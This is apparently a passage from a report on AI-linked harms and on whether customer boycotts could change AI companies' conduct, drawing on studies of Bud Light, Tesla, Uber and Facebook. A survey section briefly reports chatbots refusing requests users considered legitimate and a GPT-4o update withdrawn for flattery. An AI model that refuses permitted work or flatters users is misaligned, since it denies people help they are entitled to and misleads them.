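The 2019 paper named Amazon, which allowed a second test of whether naming a company leads it to improve. *Saving Face* (2020), by a team that included Raji and Buolamwini, used a different set of photographs and measured the gap in error rates between the groups that each program served best and worst. For guessing gender, the gap was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon. It was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had covered. But the team found large gaps on other tasks, and suggested that companies may fix only what auditors have publicly tested.

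Conditions here were unusually favourable for exposure to work. The auditors gave each company a score that anyone could compare with its rivals' scores, and a company could improve its score by updating its software. Business customers also wanted accurate software, so fixing it made the product easier to sell. Few of these conditions hold for the risk that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe.

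Voluntary commitments barely addressed the problem. Microsoft published a principle of fairness in AI a month before *Gender Shades* appeared, but the principle set no maximum gap between groups. The 2023 White House commitments included research on avoiding harmful bias, but they also set no limit that a product had to meet, and they applied to powerful general models, not to face analysis.

Bias in face recognition has outlasted these products. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested a face-search tool that police used, and the results became public in December 2025. At one of the tool's more permissive settings, the rate of false matches was 0.04 percent for white people, 5.5 percent for Black people and 9.9 percent for Black women. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement that showed no significant bias in tests. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*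 (2026) extends such audits to programs that act on a user's behalf.

### Data workers in Kenya

AI developers need people to label examples of violence and abuse so that their systems learn to recognise them. Much of this work has gone to Nairobi through Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that Sama also did most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa.

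In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time that Sama's workers had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture for OpenAI. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour. Sama replied that its workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax and that the $12.50 also covered its other costs. The pay was not unusual locally, since the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. But OpenAI could easily have afforded more. The contracts were worth about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours at $12.50, so paying every worker another $2 an hour would have added about $32,000.

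The court cases mostly concern Meta, which owns Facebook. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued over working conditions in May 2022, and 43 more moderators began a case in March 2023 (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026, *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech*). The second group argued that Meta was responsible for their conditions because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. The group later grew to about 185 people. Doctors diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them, according to medical reports filed in the case. These figures cannot show how common the disorder was among all moderators, because they cover only people who were suing and had agreed to be examined.

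Meta argued that it had never employed the moderators and that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the cases could go ahead. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that, in a further claim, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings from Meta and Sama, or 120 million per moderator. They allege intimidation and the dismissal of people who did not comply.

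The dispute was continuing in November 2026. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation, was calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The organisation objects that workers have to pursue a contractor rather than the company that benefits.

None of the eight White House commitments mentions the people who label data. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that AI companies helped to found, recommends in its guidelines that data labelers be paid at least a local living wage. Developers can ignore the guidelines without penalty. Even a developer that adopts them needs to know what its contractor pays, and outsourcing makes that harder to find out.

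### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

In 2024 xAI opened a large data centre, Colossus, in South Memphis, Tennessee, near neighbourhoods that already had heavy industry. The data centre generated much of its own electricity with gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, says xAI installed 35 turbines without permits. County officials said temporary turbines did not need permits.

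In July 2025 the county health department approved 15 permanent turbines for xAI's Memphis data centre. The Southern Environmental Law Center criticised the decision in *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). xAI responded that its emissions controls would make the site "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country", the television station WREG reported. Opponents, including the civil rights organisation NAACP, appealed. The county's air pollution board rejected the appeal by 6 votes to 1 after a seven-hour hearing that December, according to Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper.

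Studies of xAI's Memphis site reach different conclusions about its effect on air quality. University of Tennessee researchers analysed satellite data for TIME and found that average nitrogen dioxide levels had risen by 3 percent since June 2024, while peaks around the data centre had risen by 79 percent. Comparing two periods cannot rule out other causes, such as the weather. Chunrong Jia, a University of Memphis professor, modelled the emissions and found no threat to local air quality if xAI's own claims were accurate, according to The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality if company’s claims are true*. The model relied on those claims and could not test them.

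The evidence is much stronger for xAI's second data centre, Colossus 2, which draws power from turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared satellite readings near the turbines with readings 10 to 20 kilometres away, on the same days and at the same hours as in the two previous years. Between April and July 2026, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half. None of 656 urban locations in the United States had a more unusual increase. The pollution grew as xAI added turbines and spread downwind, so other local sources are unlikely to explain it.

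About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. Three-quarters are Black, and 27 percent live below the poverty line, compared with 18 percent across the county that contains Memphis. The nearest recently active official monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 kilometres away. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause 4.4 early deaths a year, a loss they value at $49 million. They modelled the fine particles that form as the pollution travels, and only half of the estimated deaths occur within about 150 kilometres of the turbines. Most are outside the area where people breathe the most nitrogen dioxide. The estimate leaves out other effects, such as childhood asthma.

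The turbines' emissions are less certain. Qiang and colleagues calculated 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour from equipment records. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) estimates 870 kilograms an hour from satellite data, about four times as much. If the higher figure is right and deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the turbines would cause closer to 18 deaths a year.

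Both figures are far above the 47 kilograms an hour that Mississippi's permit allows for 41 permanent turbines on the same site. The temporary turbines did not have to meet this limit. By late July 2026, only 14 of the 69 had catalytic equipment that removes most nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. Qiang and colleagues calculate that installing it on the rest would prevent 88 percent of the deaths.

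By their cost estimates, neither the company nor the state had much reason to insist on the catalytic equipment. Over 30 years, every $100 spent on it for new turbines would prevent about $150 to $160 of harm nationwide, but less than $30 of that in Mississippi. Over the year or two that a temporary turbine stays on one site, the equipment would prevent less harm than it costs, even counting every state. In xAI's defence, electricity from the regional grid also harms people. When Qiang and colleagues included sulphur dioxide and soot, much of which comes from the grid's coal plants, the turbines did about as much damage per unit of electricity as the grid, and with the catalytic equipment they would do less.

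Mississippi's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that its gas turbines needed no permits because they stood on trailers and would each stay less than 12 months. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency restated that such machines need permits, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. The NAACP sued xAI in April. xAI argued that it had relied on the state's advice and that lawsuits by citizen groups under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. On 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The NAACP is seeking pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

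No AI safety pledge that xAI had signed covered air pollution. Permits had more effect on its use of pollution controls. The 2025 Memphis permit requires catalytic equipment on all 15 permanent turbines. In Southaven, Mississippi did not require this equipment on temporary turbines, and xAI ran most of them without it.

### Entry-level jobs and pay

Any gains from AI that go to the already well off are harder to trace to a particular company. The clearest warning concerns young workers in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of people to compare jobs in which AI can do many of the tasks with jobs in which it can do few. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the first group and grew by 10 percent in the second. Their employment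 in the first group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had also grown by 10 percent.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying off those they had, and the decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The researchers identified these occupations partly from data that Anthropic voluntarily publishes about how people use Claude.

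Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. They found no widespread job losses. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller effect.

In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) found a similar decline in government data. Young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 16 percent relative to older workers and other industries. But the same calculation gives a fall of about 16 percent for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18 percent for that of 2008–09, long before chatbots, so young workers in these industries may suffer whenever hiring slows. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier downturns, however, which does not seem to have happened this time.

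In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of earnings and hours. They could also see which employers had adopted chatbots. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. The data end in December 2024, before AI systems could do a day's work alone, so the findings may not hold for 2026.

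By contrast, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) describes a study of individual American firms by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, in which firms that adopted AI cut junior employment relative to senior employment, mainly by hiring less. Together, these studies make it plausible that AI is closing some routes into well-paid careers, but they do not show how much of the decline in junior employment is due to AI.

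Some studies find gaps narrowing. *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI helped less educated people catch up on a work task, although the difference in underlying skill remained when they worked without it. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025, updated with data to early 2026) finds that the pay advantage of occupations more exposed to AI has shrunk since 2017. That trend did not change around the launch of ChatGPT, so AI is an unlikely cause.

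A smaller gap in performance between workers may not lead to a smaller gap in pay. An employer may respond to better novices by hiring fewer people, and those who are never hired gain nothing. Inequality may also fall at first and then rise as automation improves, as often happens in the model in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026).

*AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), models how AI could reduce wage inequality by displacing well-paid workers but increase wealth inequality, because those workers own more of the assets that rise in value. If profits from AI were distributed like American household wealth, 59 percent would go to the richest tenth of households and less than 3 percent to the poorer half.

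The White House commitments contained no promise about employment or the distribution of profits. The Dumfries House Principles mention both, but only in general terms.

### Why the people harmed could not take their business elsewhere

In all of these cases, the people who paid were mostly different from the people who bore the harm.

| Case | Who paid | Who bore the harm | What those harmed could do |
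|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | Businesses and public bodies | People whose faces the software misread | Rely on auditors and publicity |
| Kenyan data work | Meta and OpenAI, as Sama's customers | Workers in Nairobi | Sue, organise or resign |
| Turbines | Users and advertisers of xAI's services | Residents of Memphis and Southaven | Sue or oppose permits |
| Entry-level jobs | Employers that buy AI tools | Young applicants | Very little as individuals |

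Some of the people harmed may happen to be xAI customers, but their spending gives them little influence. If all 116,000 people in the most affected area around Southaven, including children, paid xAI $30 a month and cancelled together, the company would lose about $42 million a year. That is a small sum for the owner of a data centre with roughly 770,000 AI chips, and the area must have far fewer subscribers than that.

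Other customers can act on behalf of the people harmed, but leaving may hurt those people. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would cut 1,108 jobs in Nairobi after losing its contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). A customer who cares about data workers would do better to make higher pay and psychological care a condition of staying. Customers of xAI don't face this problem, because residents would benefit from cleaner turbines even if the company lost subscribers.

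An employer may buy AI to avoid hiring junior staff, in which case the harm to entry-level workers comes from the product doing what the customer wanted. A graduate who cancels a $20 subscription in protest has no influence over that purchase, and may lose a tool that rival applicants still use.

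## What boycotts of other companies achieved

Departing customers have not visibly forced a company to change in any of the AI cases so far, but customers in older industries have tried many times. Accounts of their success often confuse three outcomes: lost sales, a fall in the company's share price, and a change in its conduct. Any of these can happen without the others. In 1991 the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel adopted a policy of dismissing gay employees, and campaigners called a national boycott. Sales held steady, but the shares did 26 percent worse than expected in a single month. The company soon withdrew the policy but did not ban such discrimination until 2002, after a shareholder vote.

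### Lost sales

To measure lost sales, researchers have to estimate what the company would have sold without the boycott. They still disagree about the effect of the 2003 boycott on sales of French wine. American commentators called for a boycott of French products early that year, when France opposed the American plan to invade Iraq. Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie used weekly supermarket sales in four American cities to estimate, in a 2009 study, that the boycott cut sales of French wine by 26 percent at its peak and by 13 percent over six months.

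*French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003* (Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz, 2007) found no boycott effect in supermarket sales of nearly 4,700 wine brands. French wine's share of revenue did fall, from 3.11 percent in the 16 weeks before the boycott to 2.55 percent in the 16 weeks after it began. But Americans buy more French wine around Christmas and New Year, and it had already been losing popularity. The drop disappeared once the analysis accounted for both.

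Their objection is strong against Chavis and Leslie's simpler estimates, which did not adjust for the holidays. It is weaker against the six-month figure, which comes from a model that did adjust for the holidays and that Ashenfelter and colleagues chose not to examine. Their data also end in May 2003, before the six months were over. The University of Virginia's *Study Tracks U.S. Boycott of French-Sounding Products During 2003 Iraq War* describes a third study, which found that supermarket brands with French-sounding names also lost market share. The boycott seems most likely to have caused a modest loss lasting a few months. It did not change French foreign policy, which winemakers had no power over.

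A boycott can also raise sales. In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a large Latin food brand, praised President Trump. Opponents called for a boycott, and supporters responded with a "buycott", buying extra to help the company. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) measured the net effect from records of consumers' purchases. The boycott got more attention than the buycott on social media and in the news, but Goya's sales rose by 22 percent overall and by 56.4 percent in heavily Republican counties. The overall increase disappeared within three weeks. In heavily Democratic counties a modest boycott effect lasted up to eight weeks, according to SciTechDaily. Latino customers, the core of Goya's business, did not significantly cut their purchases.

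The boycott of Bud Light did far more damage. In April 2023 its brewer, Anheuser-Busch InBev, sent a commemorative can to Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, and prominent conservatives called for a boycott. By mid-May weekly sales were nearly 25 percent lower than a year earlier, Good Morning America reported. Purchase records from 150,000 American households show that sales were about 28 percent lower than in the two previous years during the boycott's first three months, and 32 percent lower in the last quarter of 2023. By then shops and bars had given some of Bud Light's space to other beers, so even people who had not joined the boycott were less likely to buy it. In the summer of 2024 it was only the third best-selling beer in American shops, according to WSVN.

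The brewer lost less than Bud Light did. Fortune (2023) reported that the brewer's American revenue fell by 10.5 percent in the second quarter of 2023, while some of its other beers gained market share. The same brewer makes Michelob Ultra, which pushed Bud Light into third place. An AI company could likewise keep some revenue during a boycott if customers switched from its chatbot to another firm's product that runs on its models.

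Tesla has the largest estimated losses, though they began without any organised boycott. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, bought Twitter in October 2022 and later campaigned and worked for Donald Trump. *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly car registrations in American counties with different shares of Democratic voters. Until October 2022, the more Democratic counties were taking up Teslas faster than the others. Then that trend reversed, and their purchases of other electric and hybrid cars sped up by almost the same amount. The paper estimates that Musk's politics had reduced Tesla's sales by between 1 million and 1.26 million cars by April 2025, and that the effect was still growing.

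That is probably too high, because it implies that Tesla would otherwise have sold about a million cars a year in the United States, roughly 50% more than in 2023, its best year. Industry analysts were sceptical, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025), although Gillingham replied that Tesla could have built that many. The reversal itself is harder to dismiss, because an ageing range of cars should have put off buyers of both parties. New electric rivals may have appealed more to Democrats, though.

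The date of the shock is clearer in Germany, where Musk endorsed the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) in December 2024. *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour* (Buggle, Butschek and Tenschert, 2026) compared districts by how they had voted. After the endorsement, Tesla's sales in right-leaning districts rose by as much as 30 percent relative to its sales in left-leaning ones. By the paper's estimate, Tesla sold about 13,000 fewer cars across Germany in the first half of 2025 than expected, a shortfall of 63 percent. If all the lost buyers chose other electric cars, the true loss was about 6,500, because their switching would have exaggerated the gap between Tesla and its rivals.

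Tesla owners in left-leaning districts were no more likely than those elsewhere to put their cars up for sale. Buggle and colleagues suggest that an owner loses more by selling a car than by declining to buy one. Cancelling a monthly subscription is more like declining to buy a car than selling one, because the customer pays again every month and loses little by stopping.

Sales figures alone don't show how much of a decline politics caused. Tesla's registrations in Europe fell by 26.9 percent in 2025, to 238,656, according to Jing Daily's *Tesla registrations in Europe plunge 27% in 2025* (2026). EUfactcheck argues that price, competition and the timing of new models contributed far more to Tesla's decline than Musk's image did. The comparison between German districts makes it unlikely that his image had little effect, but it doesn't show that politics caused the whole European fall.

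The table compares the estimates. For the United States, it shows Tesla's lost sales as a share of the sales it would otherwise have made.

| Case | Estimated effect on sales | Duration | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|
| French wine, 2003 | Between no effect and a 13% fall | Up to six months | France kept its policy |
| Goya, 2020 | 22% rise | Under three weeks | The chief executive refused to apologise |
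| Bud Light, 2023 | 28% to 32% fall | At least eight months | The brewer put the managers responsible on leave |
| Tesla in the United States | 40% to 45% fall | Two and a half years, to the end of the data | Musk cut back his government work in May 2025 |
| Tesla in Germany | 63% fall, or about half as many cars on the cautious estimate | Six months, to the end of the period measured | Musk backed the AfD again in August 2025 |

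Customers were probably not the only cause of Musk's partial retreat in the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla's investors had pleaded with him to step back. But the law also limited his type of government appointment to 130 days a year. He carried on in Germany, where no such limit applied.

### Falling share prices

Investors sometimes react to a boycott even when customers don't. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) studied 133 American boycotts of 177 companies from 1990 to 2005. At least one of five national newspapers had covered each boycott. According to the Kellogg School of Management, share prices fell by an average of 0.5 percent after the announcement, and by 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. For a company worth $200 billion, a 0.5 percent fall is $1 billion, which may be much more than the boycotters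 would ever have spent.

Public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought a boycott more coverage but had no direct effect on the share price. A good reputation protected a company's shares at first, but it also drew more press attention to the boycott. If AI companies are similar, a boycott of a developer known for safety would get more coverage than a boycott of one without that reputation.

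A share price reflects investors' guesses about the future, so it can recover as soon as they decide the boycott is failing. A privately owned AI developer has no daily share price, though it may worry about how much investors will pay when it next raises money.

Campaigners can also ask investors to sell their shares. During the 1980s many American universities and pension funds sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa, in protest at apartheid. In a 1999 paper, *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan studied how share prices moved when funds announced that they would sell, when companies left South Africa and when Congress imposed sanctions. They found little discernible effect on the companies or on South Africa's own markets.

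One likely reason is that if enough other investors don't care about the issue, they will buy the shares at close to the old price, and the company loses little. Teoh and colleagues measured the campaign's effect on financial markets, not on politics, so their result doesn't show whether it helped to end apartheid, either by shaming companies into leaving or by building support for sanctions.

### Winning concessions

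Most organisers want companies to change their conduct, and companies do so more often than one would expect from the sales figures. Monroe Friedman's 1985 survey used news sources and participants' accounts to identify 90 American boycotts between 1970 and 1980. Drawing on Friedman's work and his own, King estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession.

Many concessions require little sacrifice from the company. In 2001 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called a boycott of Toyota over an advertisement showing a Black man with a gold Toyota logo set in his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to increase its spending with minority businesses by 35 percent. An AI company that delayed a model could lose its lead, which is a much greater sacrifice than withdrawing an advertisement. The success rate of one in four is therefore a poor guide to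 the chance of winning a delay.

Companies seem to concede mainly to protect their reputations. King (2008) found that a boycott was most likely to win a concession when it received heavy media attention, and that this attention had more effect if the company's reputation had recently declined. King explains in Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* that the typical boycott has little effect on sales revenue. In the boycott condition set out earlier, the wider damage to reputation usually matters more than the lost margin on customers who leave.

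This evidence has two weaknesses. Journalists may give more coverage to boycotts that already look likely to succeed, so some of the apparent effect of coverage may be due to the campaign's strength. The data also end in 2005, before social media made it easy for anyone to call a boycott, so each new call may now attract less attention. Organisers had already reached the same conclusion as King. In a later book, Friedman documents their shift from trying to cut sales to trying to win news coverage.

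A company can also repair its reputation without conceding anything. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes it considered indecent. After two months the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". McDonnell and King, in *Keeping Up Appearances*, found that boycotted companies commonly respond by publicising good works. An AI developer could respond to a boycott with a new safety pledge or a research grant, so customers would need to check whether the conduct they objected to had changed.

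Boycotts can also weaken a company's political influence. Boycotted companies give less to election campaigns, and politicians return a larger share of those donations. This could matter in AI even if cancellations never changed a safety policy directly, because developers lobby over the laws that would bind them.

### Uber and Facebook

Two boycotts of technology companies are closer to the case of AI. In January 2017 New York taxi drivers stopped collecting passengers at Kennedy airport for an hour to protest against President Trump's ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. Uber announced that it had turned off surge pricing there. The boycott began, according to *Out of Site* (2019), when a Twitter user drew attention to the announcement. People took Uber's move as an attempt to profit from the strike and posted pictures of themselves deleting the app under the hashtag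 #DeleteUber.

Uber later told investors that hundreds of thousands of people had stopped using its service within days. It had about 40 million monthly riders worldwide in late 2016, so even half a million people would have been little more than 1 percent of its riders. Five days after the strike, its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, left Trump's business advisory council. Employees had also been pressing him to leave, so his decision can't be attributed to customers alone.

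Uber's share of the American market fell from 84 percent at the start of 2017 to 77 percent at the end of May, according to the data firm Second Measure, while its rival Lyft grew. The boycott was not the only cause, because in February a former engineer published an account of sexual harassment at the company. Uber's revenue still rose from $3.8 billion in 2016 to $7.9 billion in 2017, and by the end of 2017 it had 68 million monthly users, including people who ordered food. The boycott got a quick concession and probably helped Lyft, but it did not stop Uber from growing.

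The boycott of Facebook in July 2020 involved much larger customers. Civil rights groups asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for a month because of hate speech on the network, and more than 1,000 joined, including Unilever and Coca-Cola. Facebook's shares fell by about 8 percent on the day Unilever announced its decision, but soon recovered.

The boycott hardly reduced Facebook's advertising revenue. Revenue was $18.3 billion in the quarter before the boycott and $21.2 billion in the quarter that included it, compared with $17.4 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. Facebook had more than 9 million advertisers, and the top 100 brought in only 16 percent of its revenue. Facebook also sold its advertising space by auction, so when a large company stopped bidding, smaller ones could buy the space for less.

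Facebook agreed to an outside audit of how it kept advertisements away from harmful content and created a senior post for civil rights. After meeting its executives, the organisers said the company had not met most of their ten demands. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told staff that the advertisers would be back "soon enough". He had good reason to think so, since most had announced in advance that they would stay away for only a month.

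### What the strongest boycotts had in common

A close substitute helps a boycott. A Bud Light drinker could pick up a Coors from the same shelf, and an Uber passenger could open Lyft. Liaukonyte told MPR News (*Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion*, 2023) that people gave up Goya's beans more readily than its adobo seasoning, which has fewer equivalents. Small businesses that found their customers through Facebook had no comparable alternative. But a substitute is not enough, since the Goya boycott faded even though its beans had plenty of substitutes.

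For a boycott to work, the people who are offended must also be customers. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to buy Teslas, so Musk offended the people who had been buying his cars. Many of Goya's critics may never have bought many of its products, and the Latino households that did mostly kept buying. A campaign over AI safety would be weak if the people most worried about AI were the least likely to pay for it.

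In several of these cases, other people could see who bought the product. Friends notice which beer someone orders, and neighbours see the car in the drive. Bud Light drinkers who drank socially were more likely to give it up after the controversy than those who mostly drank at home. Visibility may help overcome the free-rider problem, because people who ignore the boycott risk their friends' disapproval. Hardly anyone can see which chatbot another person pays for, but Uber's critics made a similarly private choice visible by posting proof that they had deleted the app.

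A clear demand matters more for changing a company's conduct than for cutting its sales. Drinkers abandoned Bud Light without agreeing on what the brewer should do, and when it tried to calm them, it also angered some of its gay and transgender customers. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, could meet a specific demand in a day by leaving President Trump's economic advisory council. Facebook's critics asked for ten things, so the company could grant a few and claim progress.

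Longer boycotts do more damage, but they last longer partly because they are already working. Bud Light's losses continued partly because shops had reacted to the first few months of lost sales. An organiser can't decide that a boycott will last a year, but customers can avoid announcing when they will return. A boycott of a subscription may be easier to sustain, since a subscriber who has cancelled has to sign up again to come back, while a beer drinker has to resist Bud Light on every trip to the shop.

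### The boycotts nobody remembers

These features come from a handful of famous cases, which are famous partly because something dramatic happened. To learn whether a clear demand or a close substitute makes a boycott succeed, researchers would also need records of boycotts that had both and failed, but few exist. Even Friedman's and King's collections leave out most of the boycott calls that newspapers didn't cover. For example, if newspapers covered 100 of 1,000 boycotts, and 25 of those 100 won a concession but only 9 of the other 900 did, the success rate would be 25 percent among the covered boycotts and 3.4 percent overall.

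Studies that start from a systematic list of events avoid some of this problem. *Consuming Values* (Conway and Boxell, 2026) examined 116 cases in which American companies took a controversial position on a social issue, identified mainly through sudden increases in news coverage and internet searches. It used payment card data covering about a fifth of American consumption. In the month after a widely known stance, the customers who most agreed with it spent 19 percent more at the company, and those most opposed spent 12 percent less. Both effects weakened but were still present a year later. On average, revenue rose slightly.

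Bud Light and Tesla are therefore unusual. The typical company in this sample gained from controversy, partly because companies tended to take positions their own customers liked. Poor AI safety would probably attract fewer supporters, because hardly anyone buys a product to reward a company for skipping a test. But a dispute that divides customers by political party could still bring in new subscribers to replace those who leave.

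News of bad conduct is a closer comparison than a political stance. Danye Wang of the University of Iowa studied more than 500 companies from 2018 to 2020, using card payments and counts of visits to their shops. After the media reported poor environmental or social conduct, a shop often lost less than one visit a day, and in almost every case the effect did not last, according to Tippie College of Business' *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave*. Few of those reports came with an organised campaign, so the results may understate what a boycott can do. Until purchase data show otherwise, though, they suggest that a new boycott, including the 2026 campaign against OpenAI, will probably cause only a small and brief loss of sales.

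## What AI users say they want and what they pay for

A boycott of an AI company needs customers who object to its conduct, and surveys suggest there are many. Most Americans distrust AI companies and want the government to regulate AI more. But the best evidence of whether they would give up a product over a company's conduct comes from records of what they buy.

### Trust and regulation

In the most direct poll on self-regulation, now three years old, 82 percent of American voters said they did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. YouGov ran the poll in August 2023 for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, lists it in a collection of similar polls.

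Newer surveys mostly ask a slightly different question, whether people trust companies to use AI responsibly. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies "to develop and use AI responsibly", the same share as in 2024 (*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers businesses in general, most of which use AI without developing it. It found that 27 percent of Americans trusted them "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30 to 20 percent.

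Many people are also suspicious of rules that the industry drafts. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults, in which 43 percent thought such proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9 percent thought they were mainly to protect the public, and a third did not know. The answer options gave a motive for each view, which may have influenced some respondents.

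Most Americans want more regulation of AI, though the share varies with the question. In early 2026, 65 percent told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports that 76 percent of 2,980 people said so in a University of Southern California survey in October. The samples differ, so opinion may not have moved by the full 11 points. Some of the change is probably real, because Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that support for more regulation rose from 60 to 66 percent between December 2025 and October 2026. Support is highest when the question mentions no cost. In Verasight's survey, for example, 89 percent wanted an independent review of the most powerful systems before release.

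People who want more regulation do not necessarily trust the government to do it. Pew found that 67 percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, a larger share than distrusted the companies. When Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts outside government and industry, a third chose a new federal agency, and 21 percent chose AI companies. The outside audits in Illinois law and the White House accord fit the preference for independent experts, although respondents may not have been thinking of auditors whom the developer hires and pays.

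People who use AI and people who don't hold similar opinions on these questions, so AI companies have many customers who want outside supervision of the companies. In the University of Southern California survey, 73 percent of daily users thought the government was doing too little, compared with 76 percent of people who never use AI.

### What customers would pay for safety

People answering these surveys don't have to give anything up. Economists can get closer to a real decision with a choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between products that differ in price and other features. One chatbot might cost $20 a month and have no outside audit, while another costs $24 and has passed one. Researchers vary the prices and features to work out how much extra people would pay for each feature.

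If customers found an audit as attractive as a $3 cut in a chatbot's monthly price, they would be willing to pay about $3 a month for it. A company with 10 million subscribers could then recover up to $30 million a month in safety spending. But few researchers have run such experiments on the safety, privacy or ethics of chatbots, so nobody can say with confidence what the real figure is. Respondents would also learn from the experiment which product is safer, which they rarely know when they buy.

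Even research on why people choose a chatbot tends to leave out safety. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) asked users in late 2025 to rate nine reasons for choosing one, including price, speed, answer quality and recommendations from others. None concerned safety or the company's ethics. The closest was the chatbot's policy on censorship and content, which mattered most to Grok users. Awan and colleagues interpret this as the appeal of a less restrictive product.

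The same survey asked people to name their biggest frustration. Of 170 answers, 22 percent were complaints about invented facts and 15 percent were about censorship, such as refusals of requests people considered legitimate. Only 3 percent mentioned flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. The question was about the product's limitations, so few people would have mentioned worries about harm to strangers. Still, the answers suggest that some safety measures drive customers away.

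Privacy may be an exception, because it protects the paying customer. PYMNTS, which publishes research on consumer payments, calls it one of the few reasons people cut back on AI tools.

### What people would need to give up AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 1,908 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The researchers used the share who accepted each amount to estimate how much the typical user would need.

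Half of users would have accepted about $11 or less. The average was higher, at $124.50, because some people valued AI very highly and 12 percent refused even $500. Both figures had risen since July 2025, when the median was about $3.40 and the average was $98. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year, roughly 12 times the $14.2 billion that the researchers cite as worldwide consumer revenue from these products in 2025.

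The median matters more for a boycott, which depends on how many people take part. A typical user could go without AI for a month quite cheaply. This would be harder for regular users, whose median valuation was about $37 higher than that of infrequent users. The experiment did not measure how much users value a single company's product, but giving up one product should cost them less than giving up all of them, because they can switch to a rival.

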